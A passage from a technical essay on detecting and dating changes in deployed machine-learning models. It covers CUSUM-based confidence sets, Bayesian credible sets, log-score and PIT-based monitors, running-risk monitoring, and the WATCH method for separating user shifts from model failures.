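A monitor with too short an average run length makes the date less precise, because rₜ shrinks and the test has to become stricter. With the CUSUM threshold held at 1,000, moving the onset from observation 500 to observation 20,000 widened the universal set from 12.6 dates to 22.1. An operator who expects a model to work well for a long time should set a higher threshold, both to date the onset more precisely and to avoid false alarms.

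An earlier method, published by Yanhong Wu in 2007, gives approximate sets and works only with CUSUM. At shifts of 0.5 and 0.6 standard deviations, Wu's sets were slightly larger than the adaptive ones but contained the onset less often, 77 to 84 per cent of the time compared with 90 to 92 per cent. The target was 90 per cent.

### The same sets for the classifier

A one-standard-deviation shift provides 0.5 units of log evidence per observation. The classifier's change provides about a twelfth as much, so its sets should contain about twelve times as many dates, or around 115 for the adaptive set and 150 for the universal one. The universal figure agrees with the direct calculation, in which the test needs about 80 healthy cases to rule out a date that is too early and about 70 bad ones to rule out a date that is too late.

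This scaling seems to overestimate the size of the set slightly. It predicts 37 dates for a shift of half a standard deviation and 26 for a shift of 0.6, while the simulations gave about 34 and 23. For the classifier, 100 dates is a reasonable rough estimate when the analyst knows both error rates. If the analyst knows the rates only partly, the set could easily be twice as large.

Whether 100 cases is precise enough depends on the traffic. A service with 10,000 checked cases a day reaches 100 in about a quarter of an hour, which is precise enough to tell a morning release from an afternoon one. A hospital model with 20 checked cases a day takes five days to reach 100, and several possible causes may fall within that period.

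### Wrapping a windowed monitor

Saha and Ramdas's procedure requires only that the monitor can be run on simulated data, so it can be used with a monitor based on windowed evidence.

The hydrological test, applied to the classifier, rejects the healthy model when a window of 100 cases contains 16 or more errors. If the monitor raises an alarm at the first such window, the analyst can simulate healthy streams with a 10 per cent error rate and record when each first triggers an alarm. By a rough calculation, only about a third of the streams would reach case 1,000 without one. The threshold for rejecting an onset date at case 1,000 is then about 60 instead of 20.6, and the set of dates not rejected typically reaches back about 110 cases before the onset instead of 80. The windowed test's many false alarms therefore reduce precision somewhat, but they do not invalidate the conditional guarantee.

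Here the analyst uses the window only to decide when to look for an onset. The dates come from the likelihoods of the individual cases, so the analyst must specify what kind of change to look for, which the hydrological test did not require. The adaptive version allows the two methods to be combined more closely, because its guarantee holds for any test statistic. An analyst could use as the statistic the distance between a candidate date and the point where the evidence curve turns down, then simulate records with an onset at that date to see how large the distance usually is. This would provide the margin of error that the hydrologists' dates lack, but it would first require a program to find the turning point, because judging thousands of simulated curves by eye is impractical.

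Both methods depend on simulating data from before the change. The hydrologists already simulate thousands of error-free records to build their reference distribution, and they could run the alarm rule on the same records to estimate rₜ. But each record uses parameter values drawn from a prior, so the estimate averages over soils. Saha and Ramdas's guarantee is meant to hold whichever healthy behaviour is the true one. They allow for uncertainty about the true behaviour only if one member of the healthy class makes the monitor fire at least as early as any other, in which case they simulate from that member.

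The worst case to simulate is easy to identify for error rates. If a healthy classifier errs at most 10 per cent of the time, the analyst simulates an error rate of exactly 10 per cent. Saha and Ramdas do the equivalent for film reviews that a small language model labels positive or negative. They date the fall from more than 60 per cent positive to less than 40, and simulate the healthy stream at exactly 60 per cent. A soil model with fifteen uncertain parameters, however, has no obvious worst case.

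### Doing without a model of healthy data

Saha and Ramdas (2026) largely remove the need for a model. They score each observation and rank it among the observations from the candidate date t up to that point. If t is the onset, these observations all come from the same conditions and every rank is equally likely. If t is too early, observations from before and after the change are mixed and the ranks drift. The analyst bets on that drift, multiplying the evidence against t at each step by 1 + λ(p − 0.5), where p is the rank rescaled to between 0 and 1 and λ is a stake chosen from past data. A second series of bets runs backwards from t to detect candidates that are too late.

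If the monitor uses only such ranks, its false alarms follow the same pattern for any healthy distribution, so the analyst can estimate rₜ by running the monitor on random numbers. A windowed-evidence monitor uses the model's probabilities, so its false alarms can depend on the healthy distribution. It therefore needs a further assumption unless it limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

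The theorem shows that the size of these sets can stay bounded without a model of the data, but only experiments can show how large the sets are in practice. The constants in the theorem's condition on the detection delay are too loose to predict their size. For a one-standard-deviation shift at observation 1,000, scored by the raw value, the condition would require a delay of roughly 800,000 observations.

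### Where independence matters

Hinkley's result and the universal sets assume that observations are independent. The adaptive sets can also be used with dependent observations if the analyst knows the form of the dependence well enough to simulate it. Saha and Ramdas tested this on a sequence of zeros and ones in which each value depends on the previous value. At the onset, the chance that a zero is followed by a one drops from 75 to 25 per cent. With a target of 90 per cent, the sets contained the onset in 91 to 92 per cent of runs and included about 23 dates on average.

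The rank-based sets need exchangeability, a weaker condition than independence. It means that shuffling the observations within the healthy period, or within the changed one, would not alter their joint probability. Errors at a constant rate satisfy this condition, but if errors peak every Monday, it fails and the ranks would drift even without a change. None of the three versions covers dependence of an unknown form.

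### The Bayesian alternative

Bayesian analysis gives a set of dates more directly. *A Bayesian approach to inference about a change-point in a sequence* (Smith, 1975) bases inference on the posterior probability of each possible date and works out the case of binomial data, which includes error counts. The retrospective changepoint test gives the same probabilities for each split of the record. With known error rates and equal prior probabilities, the relative probability of two dates again depends only on the cases between them. If cases 991 to 1,000 contain two errors, an onset at 991 is 1.6 times as probable as one at 1,001. If they contain none, it is 0.3 times as probable.

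Berlind and colleagues form a *credible set* by adding dates in order of decreasing probability until the total reaches the stated level, say 90 per cent. No smaller set has that much probability. A confidence set only includes or excludes each date, but the posterior also ranks them, which helps an engineer decide which of two releases to investigate first. *On two estimates related to the change-point problem* (2011) reports an earlier finding that a Bayes estimate with a uniform prior over dates is more efficient than the maximum-likelihood date. For small shifts, the root-mean-square error is about 4.4σ²/Δ² for the Bayes estimate and 5.1σ²/Δ² for maximum likelihood, or roughly 55 and 64 cases for the classifier.

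The stated 90 per cent is a probability given the model and the prior. It holds on average over repeated use if the dates of onsets and the sizes of changes follow the prior, but it need not hold for each date separately. Suppose an analyst puts most of the prior probability on release days, and nine in ten onsets do fall on them. The credible sets could contain 94 per cent of those onsets but only half of the onsets with no release to explain them, and the average would still be about 90 per cent.

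The two kinds of probability agree in one important case. Fotopoulos and colleagues note that the posterior under a uniform prior matches a distribution that Cobb derived in 1978 without a prior, by conditioning on the data around the onset. So if the analyst knows the behaviour before and after the onset, observations are independent and the onset is far from either end of the record, a 90 per cent credible set should contain the onset about 90 per cent of the time, wherever it falls. This argument applies to records of fixed length. It may not hold for a record that stops at an alarm 13 observations after the onset, because the length of that record depends on the data and the onset is very close to its end.

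Berlind and colleagues report that in simulations their credible sets were about a tenth the size of those from competing methods and still achieved the stated coverage. Their method analyses a complete record, which may contain several changes, so this result may not hold when a monitor determines where the record ends.

After a false alarm, a model that assumes exactly one change will still produce a 90 per cent credible set, made up entirely of dates when nothing happened. Including "no change yet" among the hypotheses, as the recursion of Adams and MacKay does, addresses this problem. The posterior then gives a probability that the alarm is false, which the confidence set cannot do, but this probability depends heavily on the hazard rate. An analyst can check how a credible set behaves after an alarm by simulating streams with onsets at known dates, running the monitor on them, and counting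 how often the set contains the true date when the alarm is genuine.

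## What takes the place of model evidence when the model is a frozen neural network?

The soil model's evidence is an average over parameter values that nobody knows. A deployed neural network leaves nothing to average over, because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed until someone retrains or replaces it. If an analyst puts all the prior probability on the deployed weights ŵ, the integral reduces to a single product:

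p(D | M) = p(y₁ | x₁, ŵ) × p(y₂ | x₂, ŵ) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, ŵ)

Here xᵢ is the input in case i and yᵢ is the observed outcome, so each factor is the probability the network assigned to that outcome. The logarithm of one factor is the *log score* of that case, and the log evidence of a frozen model is the sum of its log scores.

Evidence for a model with uncertain parameters is also a product of one-step predictions, as in the Bayesian recursion, but each prediction comes from a model that has already updated on the earlier data. A frozen network does not update. In *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Katz (2026) calls the gap between a deployed model and one that had kept updating "learning debt", and says its most direct sign is a poor log score over a rolling window of fresh outcomes.

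### What freezing removes, and what it loses

Suppose the classifier from the running example chooses between two answers and always gives its choice a probability of 90 per cent. A correct answer then scores log 0.9, or −0.105, and an error scores log 0.1, or −2.303. Before the onset, a window of 100 cases has an average total score of −32.5. As cases from the bad period fill the window, the average total falls steadily to −54.5 and stays there while the error rate remains 20 per cent.

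A frozen network cannot compensate for a misfit by moving to other parameter values, as the soil model could, so if its score recovers, either conditions have changed again or the recovery is due to chance. González, Akyildiz and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging state-space models for Bayesian filtering under misspecified dynamics*, show how compensation can raise evidence. They prove that a model with the wrong dynamics can have higher evidence on the same data when it is pushed slightly towards each new observation. That helps a forecaster who has to work with a wrong model, but it would hide the misfit from someone trying to date it.

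Freezing also removes a clue to the cause, since there are no best-fitting parameter values to track across windows. Katz partly replaces this clue with a *shadow model*, a lightweight model that the operator refits on recent data and compares with the deployed one. If both predict badly, the fault may lie in the inputs, the labels or the software that joins them. If the shadow model predicts much better, Katz concludes that the world has changed. This is a little hasty, because a shadow model would also outperform a deployed model damaged by a faulty update.

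Log scores take very little computation, but the operator needs the network's predicted probabilities for each answer as well as the labels. The scores also have no lower limit. If the network gave the actual outcome a probability of 1 in 10,000, the score is −9.2, the same as four ordinary errors in the example combined, so one overconfident mistake can produce a dip in a short window.

### Putting uncertainty back into the weights

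An analyst who wants evidence in the full sense could treat the frozen weights as uncertain. The hydrologists' brute-force method coped with fifteen parameters, but it will not work for a network with millions of weights. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that weights drawn at random from a prior will practically never fit the data. Other sampling methods move in small steps from the prior towards weights that do fit, but Lotfi and colleagues report that nobody had yet used these successfully to estimate the evidence of networks that large.

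The usual shortcut is the *Laplace approximation*. It starts from the trained weights, measures how sharply the fit worsens around them, and treats the plausible weights as a Gaussian cloud with that shape. With d weights and a cloud of covariance Σ, the estimate is

log p(D | M) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) + log p(ŵ) + (d/2) log 2π + ½ log det Σ

The first term is the sum of log scores, and the others account for the prior and for the size of the region around ŵ where weights fit about as well. For a network with a million weights, the curvature matrix has a trillion entries, so practical versions keep only parts of it.

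The Laplace approximation also covers only one solution, whereas a network usually has many equally good ones. Lotfi and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a model whose prediction is sin(w), where w lies between −α and α. Because the sine repeats, widening the range leaves the share of good values of w about the same, so the true evidence hardly changes. The Laplace estimate keeps falling, however, because it counts only one peak. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) treats the method as a pragmatic local estimate around one trained solution. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) adds that the method is known to cause severe underfitting. It is still used to choose hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, as explained in *laplax* (2025), a paper on software for this purpose.

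*Variational inference* replaces the single measurement of curvature with an optimisation. The analyst adjusts an approximate distribution over the weights to raise a lower bound on the log evidence. This accounts for weights some distance from the trained solution, but it requires several more passes of training, which a windowed version would have to repeat at every window position.

Even if the evidence could be calculated exactly, the choice of average would matter. An average over the prior describes the network before training, not the one deployed. The useful quantity for a monitor is the probability of the recent window given the training data, averaged over the weights that remain plausible after training. This average is close to the frozen model's own score if those weights all make nearly the same predictions. If their predictions differ, some of the weights may happen to suit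 the changed conditions and compensate for the deployed model's misfit.

### The dispute over marginal likelihood

Lotfi and colleagues also object that marginal likelihood, another name for evidence, can favour the model that predicts new data worse, even when computed exactly. They generated 100 noisy points from a curve made of sine and cosine waves up to the ninth order, then compared a model that allowed nine orders with one that allowed three. The nine-order model fitted the true curve much better, but its log evidence was 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the three-order model.

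This happens because the evidence is a product of one-step predictions, in which early terms count as much as later ones, and under a vague prior the flexible model predicts the first few points very badly. It was the better predictor after about 50 points, but its total did not catch up until there were 297. Lotfi and colleagues therefore propose dropping the early terms, which gives the *conditional marginal likelihood*. When they fitted both models to 85 points and scored only the remaining 15, the ninth-order model scored better, 28.9 to 11.45.

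They found the same disagreement in 25 image-recognition networks. With a tight prior on the weights, networks with higher Laplace evidence tended to be more accurate on test images. As they loosened the prior, the correlation turned negative on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, although the prior hardly affected the networks' accuracy.

ICLR Blogposts' *On Bayesian Model Selection* accepts much of the case against marginal likelihood but doubts the proposed remedy, a conditional version of it. The post argues that the conditional version is close to ordinary cross-validation, which scores a model on data held back from training. In a small regression experiment, the conditional version, calculated on half the data, identified the best of three models only after about four-fifths of the data had arrived. The post also uncovered a bug in the first version of the paper, where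 the code for the neural-network comparison calculated the average loss on held-back data instead of the joint probability of those data.

Lotfi and colleagues replied that the bug affected one panel of one figure, that the corrected result led to the same conclusion, and that most of their experiments used exact calculations. They had never offered the conditional version as a replacement for cross-validation. They also don't regard sensitivity to the prior as a defect, since marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were under that prior. According to the post, however, loss on held-back data, averaged over sampled weights, still tracked test accuracy better than the conditional version did.

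Much of this dispute disappears when the weights are frozen. With a single set of weights, the joint probability of the held-back data is the product of the separate predicted probabilities, so the two quantities that the faulty code confused differ only in sign and scale. Monitoring also differs from choosing among networks to train, because it tests whether recent data could have come from one fixed hypothesis. Lotfi and colleagues defend this use of marginal likelihood.

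The objection still applies to the other model in the comparison, which describes how the data behave after a change. Each candidate onset starts a new, usually short stretch of data, and in a short stretch most of the evidence comes from early predictions, which depend mainly on the prior. This is why narrowing the range of possible error rates made the classifier's Bayes factor react sooner.

### Harder text lowers the score

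A language model gives a probability to each *token*, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. An operator could therefore treat users' messages as the data and follow the average log score per token, without waiting for any labels. Unfortunately, this average depends on the users at least as much as on the model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from a standard identity for data with distribution Q and a model with distribution P:

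expected log score = −KL(Q ‖ P) − H(Q)

KL(Q ‖ P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the data from the model, is the misfit. H(Q), the *entropy* of the data, measures how unpredictable they are even to someone who knows Q exactly. If users move from small talk to technical writing, H(Q) can rise and the score can fall while the model fits as well as before.

*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) gives an extreme case. The open model Llama-3-8B assigned the first token of the phrase "distortions-sensitive" in a scientific abstract a probability of about two in a million. The probability was low because the phrase was new, not because anything was wrong with the model. That token's log-probability of −13.1 is enough to lower the average of a 100-token message by 0.13.

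The score can also rise when it should fall. Image models trained on varied photographs give higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to photographs like those that were. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem attribute this to the lower entropy of the house-number pictures.

Users' text changes in practice. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI models. Their similarity measure, on which values near 0 mean a large shift, averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and 0.05 between prompts from different regions. If an operator opened a service to a second region, the raw score could therefore change by a large amount that day.

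### A reference for each input

The remedy is to compare each score with the score expected for that input. The hydrologists already do this by running every simulation on the same weather record, so their reference allows for wet and dry weeks. For a frozen classifier, we can compute the expected score from the network's own probabilities. If the network gives its choice a probability p, and that probability is right, the log score averages p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

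The earlier classifier's cases are either routine, with a 5 per cent error rate, or difficult, with a 30 per cent error rate. Suppose it assigns each case the correct error probability, and one case in five is difficult. The table compares two ways its overall error rate could double.

| | Average log score | Expected from its own probabilities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | −0.281 | −0.281 | 0 |
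| Difficult cases rise to three in five | −0.446 | −0.446 | 0 |
| Errors double on every kind of case | −0.450 | −0.281 | −0.169 |

The raw score falls by almost the same amount in both cases. Only the difference from the expected score shows that the classifier has become worse at its task in one of them. This comparison assumes that the stated probabilities were correct to begin with. If they were not, the difference has a baseline other than zero, which the operator must measure and which may itself depend on the mix of cases.

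Language models need a baseline for the gap between their actual and expected log scores. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the entropy of text that models generate with the models' log loss (minus the log score) on human text. The two should be equal if a model is well calibrated. In models trained only to predict text, entropy was too high and grew with the length of the output. Further training to follow instructions lowered the entropy and raised the log loss, and in the largest models the entropy ended up too low. The paper measured entropy on generated text, not along users' messages, so its figures do not give the size of the baseline gap. They suggest that a healthy instruction-trained model would have a lower log score on human text than its own predictions imply.

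Two methods build the reference without relying on the model's own entropy. One subtracts the log score that a second model gives to the same text. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that H(Q) then cancels on average, leaving the difference between the two models' misfits. This difference is easy to interpret only while the second model fits the new text about as well as the old. The other method scores many slight variations of each text, subtracts their average log-probability from the original's, and divides the result by their standard deviation. *Efficient Detection of LLM-generated Texts with a Bayesian Surrogate Model* (2023) does this to recognise machine-written text. The extra scoring would take a lot of compute on heavy traffic.

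None of this helps if the model wrote the text it is scoring. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, show that the log-probability of a token sampled from the model, plus the entropy of the distribution it came from, averages exactly zero whether the text is good or bad. When a model repeats one phrase with near certainty, both terms are close to zero, so their sum gives a monitor no signal. In the paper's artificial token streams, a monitor built on this sum raised an alarm in 63 per cent of healthy streams and in only 42 per cent of those containing a confident loop. The outcomes being scored therefore have to come from outside the model, as labels do.

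### Evidence for a small model of calibration

The remaining substitute is to compute evidence for a simple statistical model of the network's errors instead of for the network itself. In the classifier example, this meant comparing a fixed error rate of 10 per cent with an unknown one. The evidence integral has an exact solution and takes little computation, but the analyst can find only the kinds of change that the simple model describes. An analyst who models only the error rate, for instance, will miss a change that makes the network more confident in its errors but leaves their number the same.

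*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduces PITMonitor, which tracks calibration as a whole. It uses the *probability integral transform* (PIT), the probability that a forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If a network predicts 20 with a standard deviation of 2 and the outcome is 23, the PIT is 0.93. When forecasts are perfectly calibrated, PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Overconfident forecasts produce too many PITs near 0 and 1, and forecasts that are too low produce too many near 1. The PIT also compares each outcome with the forecast for its own input, so harder inputs don't make the spread uneven as long as their forecasts are suitably wider.

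PITMonitor does not require an even spread, only a stable one. It therefore ignores a network that has been miscalibrated from the start and looks for a departure from the network's own past. The steps for each new case are:

1. Rank its PIT among all those so far, and rescale the rank to a number p between 0 and 1, with a random element to break up the steps between ranks. If nothing has changed, every value of p is equally likely.
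2. Find which of B equal bins p falls into, and multiply B by that bin's share of the earlier values. The result is e, the factor by which the evidence grows or shrinks.
3. Update the running evidence M and raise an alarm if it has reached 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm.

Suppose there are four bins, each starting with a count of 1, and after twelve cases the counts are 3, 3, 3 and 7. The next value gives e = 4 × 7/16, or 1.75, if it falls in the fullest bin, and 0.75 if it falls in any other. The average of e is 1 when all bins are equally likely, so M tends to grow only if the values keep falling in the same bins.

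As Shin and colleagues do, the monitor starts a new e-process at every case, with weights that add up to 1. The weight for case t is 1/(t(t + 1)), and the whole collection needs only one line:

Mₜ = eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1/(t(t + 1)))

With α at 5 per cent, the alarm threshold is 20, and the chance that a stable network ever sets off the alarm is at most 5 per cent, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee makes late onsets harder to detect. The e-process that starts at case 1,001 has a weight of about one in a million, so on its own it would have to grow about 20-million-fold to trigger the alarm.

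After an alarm, Farran dates the onset with a Bayes factor. For every possible split s, one hypothesis makes all the bins equally probable after s. The other gives the bins unknown probabilities and averages over a prior for them. If n values follow the split and c_b of them fall in bin b, the ratio is

BF(s) = Bⁿ × Γ(B/2)/Γ(n + B/2) × ∏ Γ(c_b + ½)/Γ(½)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the product runs over the bins. The estimated onset is the first case after the split with the largest ratio. So model evidence still supplies the date, but it is evidence for a histogram and not for the network.

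### How PITMonitor performed

Farran trained a network on 10,000 simulated cases and then ran it on 10,000 test streams for each of three kinds of change. Every stream had 2,500 healthy cases followed by 2,500 changed ones. The table gives average delays and dating errors, both measured in number of cases, and includes the delay of ADWIN, the adaptive-window method, for comparison.

| Change | PITMonitor's delay | Error in PITMonitor's date | ADWIN's delay |
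|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, affecting all inputs | 77 | 1.2 | 27 |
| Gradual, over 500 cases | 189 | 6.8 | 27 |
| In three widening stages | 1,919 | 1,839 | 115 |

PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8 per cent of streams, within its 5 per cent limit, and a true alarm in the other 96.2 per cent. ADWIN was faster, and raised false alarms in only 0.9 per cent of streams and true alarms in 99.1 per cent. Farran replies that ADWIN's low false-alarm rate applies to 2,500 healthy cases and is not guaranteed for a longer stream.

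Four of the other six methods raised false alarms in more than 90 per cent of streams, but the comparison puts them at a disadvantage. Farran used the default settings for all six. Two of those four methods, and the other two, accept only right-or-wrong outcomes as input, so Farran counted a prediction as wrong whenever its error exceeded the training median. Even a healthy network would then appear to be wrong about half the time.

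The dates for the abrupt change are impressively accurate, with an average error of just over one case. But an error that small implies that the change was large relative to the noise, and the running classifier's date could never be so precise. Farran reports no set of plausible dates around the estimate. But PITMonitor uses only ranks, so if a stable network's PITs are independent, an operator could compute one of Saha and Ramdas's rank-based confidence sets after the alarm.

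Weaker changes may be much harder to detect. Farran's formula gives the average growth factor at a given point after the onset. Suppose 2,500 healthy cases have filled 100 bins evenly, and 77 changed cases have followed. If the changed values of p all fall in the lowest and highest bins, half in each, the next factor averages 2.4. If they are only twice as likely to fall in the upper half of the range as in the lower, it averages 1.003. The signal also fades over time, because the monitor ranks each new PIT against a growing number from the changed period. Farran therefore warns that a change after a long stable period may never trigger the alarm, and suggests using fewer bins or resetting the histogram periodically.

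Farran lists other limits. An improvement in calibration sets off the alarm just as a deterioration does, although the histogram of PITs afterwards helps to tell them apart. Brief faults may go unnoticed. The guarantee requires a healthy network's PITs to be independent and identically distributed, as they were by design in the simulated streams. A real network that is overconfident only on difficult cases would violate this requirement whenever the share of such cases changed.

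The most serious limit for dating appears when a change spreads in stages. In those streams, the fault first affected a small region of the inputs, then widened twice at equal intervals, so the last stage began roughly 1,670 cases after the onset. PITMonitor's estimated date was wrong by 1,839 cases on average. In a separate check, it was closer to the start of the strongest stage than to the true onset in 9,629 of 10,000 runs. The Bayes factor is highest for the split after which the values look least even, and including the milder early stages makes them look more even. Farran considers the strongest change useful to know about, and it may be for someone deciding when the fault became serious. But ADWIN's alarm, which isn't meant to date the onset, came 115 cases after it on average, far closer than PITMonitor's estimate. An operator who reviewed decisions only from the estimated date would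 miss about 1,800 that the network made after the fault began.

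## Can a monitor tell a change in the users from a failure of the model?

The date of a change in a model's users is a poor guide to when the model stopped fitting its data, because the model can stay just as accurate after such a change or become less accurate while its users seem the same.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then tested it on each later half-year. The data shifted over time, yet the model performed almost as well as before. But a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 got clearly worse as the share of patients of other ages in the test data grew.

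How much accuracy falls when the inputs change also depends on the model. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them all on another. Accuracy fell from 98.2 to 84.4 per cent for the weakest classifier and from 98.8 to 91.5 per cent for the strongest.

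*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation in which a mental-health classifier lost precision while tests on its three most important inputs found no significant change. A measure of change across all 22 inputs occasionally raised alerts, but it had also done so before the drift began, because with so many inputs, one often looks unusual by chance.

Suppose that younger people start using the classifier from the running example at case 601, and it handles them as well as its earlier users. At case 1,001 its error rate doubles for an unrelated reason. A monitor of the inputs would at best date the change in users to case 601. An operator who took this as the onset of the misfit would needlessly review 400 decisions made before the error rate rose. If the younger users had arrived at case 1,401 instead, the operator would have missed the first 400 decisions made after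 it rose.

Dolin and colleagues would run their separate test for a loss of performance only after finding a change in the data. One of their tests for such a change uses labels. An operator who skipped it and tested only the inputs would never have checked the mental-health classifier's performance.

### Monitoring the average error since deployment

Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed in 2022 to monitor harm directly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, set out the method before extending it. *Risk* here means expected loss, such as the error rate. The *running risk* is the average risk over all the time steps since deployment:

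R̄ₜ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ)/t

The operator chooses a tolerance, ε, for how far the running risk may exceed the risk under healthy conditions. Neither risk is known exactly, so the monitor computes an upper bound U on the healthy risk from labelled cases collected before deployment, and a lower bound Lₜ on the running risk from labelled cases collected since. It raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U + ε

The lower bound is a *confidence sequence*: with a stated probability, it holds at all time steps simultaneously, so the operator can check it after every case. If the running risk never exceeds the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the two bounds. This guarantee requires independent observations and a loss with known limits, but no assumption about how the data change. New users who do not change the model's error rate will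 rarely trigger an alarm, however different their inputs are.

An average since deployment responds slowly to a late change, however, because the healthy cases stay in it. In the running example, after 1,000 healthy cases and n bad ones, the running error rate is

10% + 10% × n/(1,000 + n)

The average over all cases passes the limit 250 cases after the onset if the tolerance is 2 percentage points, and 1,000 cases after it if the tolerance is 5 points. Both delays would be ten times as long if the model had worked well for 10,000 cases before the change instead of 1,000. If a fault began after the first 1,000 cases and lasted only 200, the average would peak at 11.7 per cent and never pass even the 2-point limit. By contrast, the average over a moving window of 100 cases reaches 15 per cent about 50 cases after the onset.

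These delays assume that the operator knows every error rate exactly. With 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment and a 2.5 per cent chance that the bound fails, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, adds 4.3 percentage points to the estimated healthy rate. A tolerance of 2 points brings the limit to about 16.3 per cent, which the running error rate reaches some 1,700 cases after the onset. The alarm comes later, because the lower bound on the running error rate must also pass the limit.

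Zhang and colleagues show the same effect with a small language model that answers questions. From step 200, they gave it harder prompts, which it could not answer correctly. The true running risk passed the limit at step 280, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor raised an alarm at about step 530. So even a monitor that measured the true running risk exactly would not have raised an alarm in the first 80 steps after the onset.

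The method outputs only an alarm, so an operator who wants to find the onset has to keep the individual losses and search them afterwards, for example by splitting the record at each possible point. The step at which the running risk passed the limit can't be used as the onset, because it depends on the tolerance and on how long the model had worked well.

### WATCH and the change that inputs can explain

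In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to allow for a change in the users while still reacting to other changes. They start from a *conformal p-value*, which ranks how badly the model did on the newest case against how badly it did on earlier ones. Suppose the score is the size of the prediction error, and of 99 earlier scores, four are larger than the newest and the rest are smaller. The p-value then lies between 0.04 and 0.05, and a random number sets its exact value. If the cases are exchangeable, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

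The monitor bets against this, as PITMonitor and the rank-based confidence sets do. Each new p-value multiplies its capital by

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

Here ε is the bet, not the tolerance. It can be −1 (a bet on small p-values), 1 (a bet on large ones) or 0 (no bet), and the monitor spreads its capital over the three. The resulting process is a *conformal test martingale*, meaning that while nothing has changed, the expected capital after the next case equals the present capital. If nothing changes, the chance that the capital ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1 per cent. No bet can multiply the capital by more than 1.5, so an alarm that requires hundredfold growth takes at least 12 cases, even after a drastic change.

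This standard martingale also reacts to harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues tested it on data from a survey of medical spending, in which the inputs shifted after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. The martingale raised an alarm even though the model's prediction intervals, which were meant to contain 90 per cent of outcomes, contained more than that after the shift.

WATCH avoids such alarms by weighting each earlier case in proportion to g(x)/f(x), where x is the case's input and f and g are the input densities for the old and new users. It estimates this ratio with a second classifier, which learns to distinguish new inputs from old ones.

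The classifier with routine and difficult cases shows the effect. Among 100 earlier cases, 80 are routine, with four errors, and 20 are difficult, with six. If the share of difficult cases rises to three in five, each difficult case gets a weight of 0.6/0.2, or 3, and each routine case a weight of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The weighted error rate of the earlier cases is then

(6 × 3 + 4 × 0.5)/100 = 20%

This equals the error rate of the new cases, so the p-values stay evenly spread and the monitor raises no alarm. If instead the inputs had stayed the same and the errors had doubled on every kind of case, the weights would have stayed at 1. The monitor would have compared the new error rate of 20 per cent with the old rate of 10 per cent, and its capital would have grown.

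One can object to calling the first of these changes benign, because the users now get twice as many wrong answers and the monitor, by design, raises no alarm. Prinster and colleagues judge safety by whether the prediction intervals (or, for a classifier, sets of possible answers) still contain the truth 90 per cent of the time. Their method reweights these too, so the sets can grow to maintain coverage. Coverage is a reasonable standard for someone who uses the sets, but someone who acts on the model's single best answer has been harmed and would be better served by a monitor of the running risk. The two monitors give different results here because they measure misfit against different references.

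### Separating the causes

WATCH also runs a martingale on the inputs alone, scoring each new case by its distance from the nearest earlier ones. When this martingale passes a set level, the main monitor starts to adjust its weights. Together, the results from the two suggest whether the users changed or the model failed.

| Inputs-only martingale | Main monitor | Diagnosis in WATCH |
|---|---|---|
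| high | silent | mild covariate shift, which the weights can handle |
| high | alarm | covariate shift too extreme for the weights |
| low | alarm | concept shift |

Prinster and colleagues illustrate these shifts with a model that predicts sepsis from age. An influx of young adults is a mild shift, because the training data contain many of them and their risk is easy to predict. A population much older than the one the model was trained on is an extreme shift, because there are too few comparable cases to reweight. The arrival of a new microbe that is especially severe in children is a concept shift.

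In tests on small photographs, WATCH separated mild changes from extreme ones as one would hope. When brightness changed slightly and more than half of the images were left clean, the standard martingale raised an alarm and WATCH did not. WATCH reacted to a stronger change without raising an alarm, and raised one only at the strongest level, with just 30 per cent of the images clean.

The diagnosis is better at distinguishing a change in the users from other causes than at distinguishing a change in the world from a change in the model. A faulty update doesn't change the inputs, so it produces the same pattern as a concept shift. To tell the two apart, the operator would need other evidence, such as a release log or a stored copy of the old model to run on the same cases.

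Weighting also goes wrong when a fault in the data pipeline looks like a change in the users, as in the music-service example. Leest and colleagues estimated the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. When subscribers really became less active, reweighting old cases gave an average error of 0.01. When a failed table join replaced half the activity records with zeros, the error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed, because the reweighting counted active subscribers with missing records as inactive. WATCH uses the same kind of weights, so its diagnosis depends on correctly recorded inputs.

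### How quickly WATCH reacts

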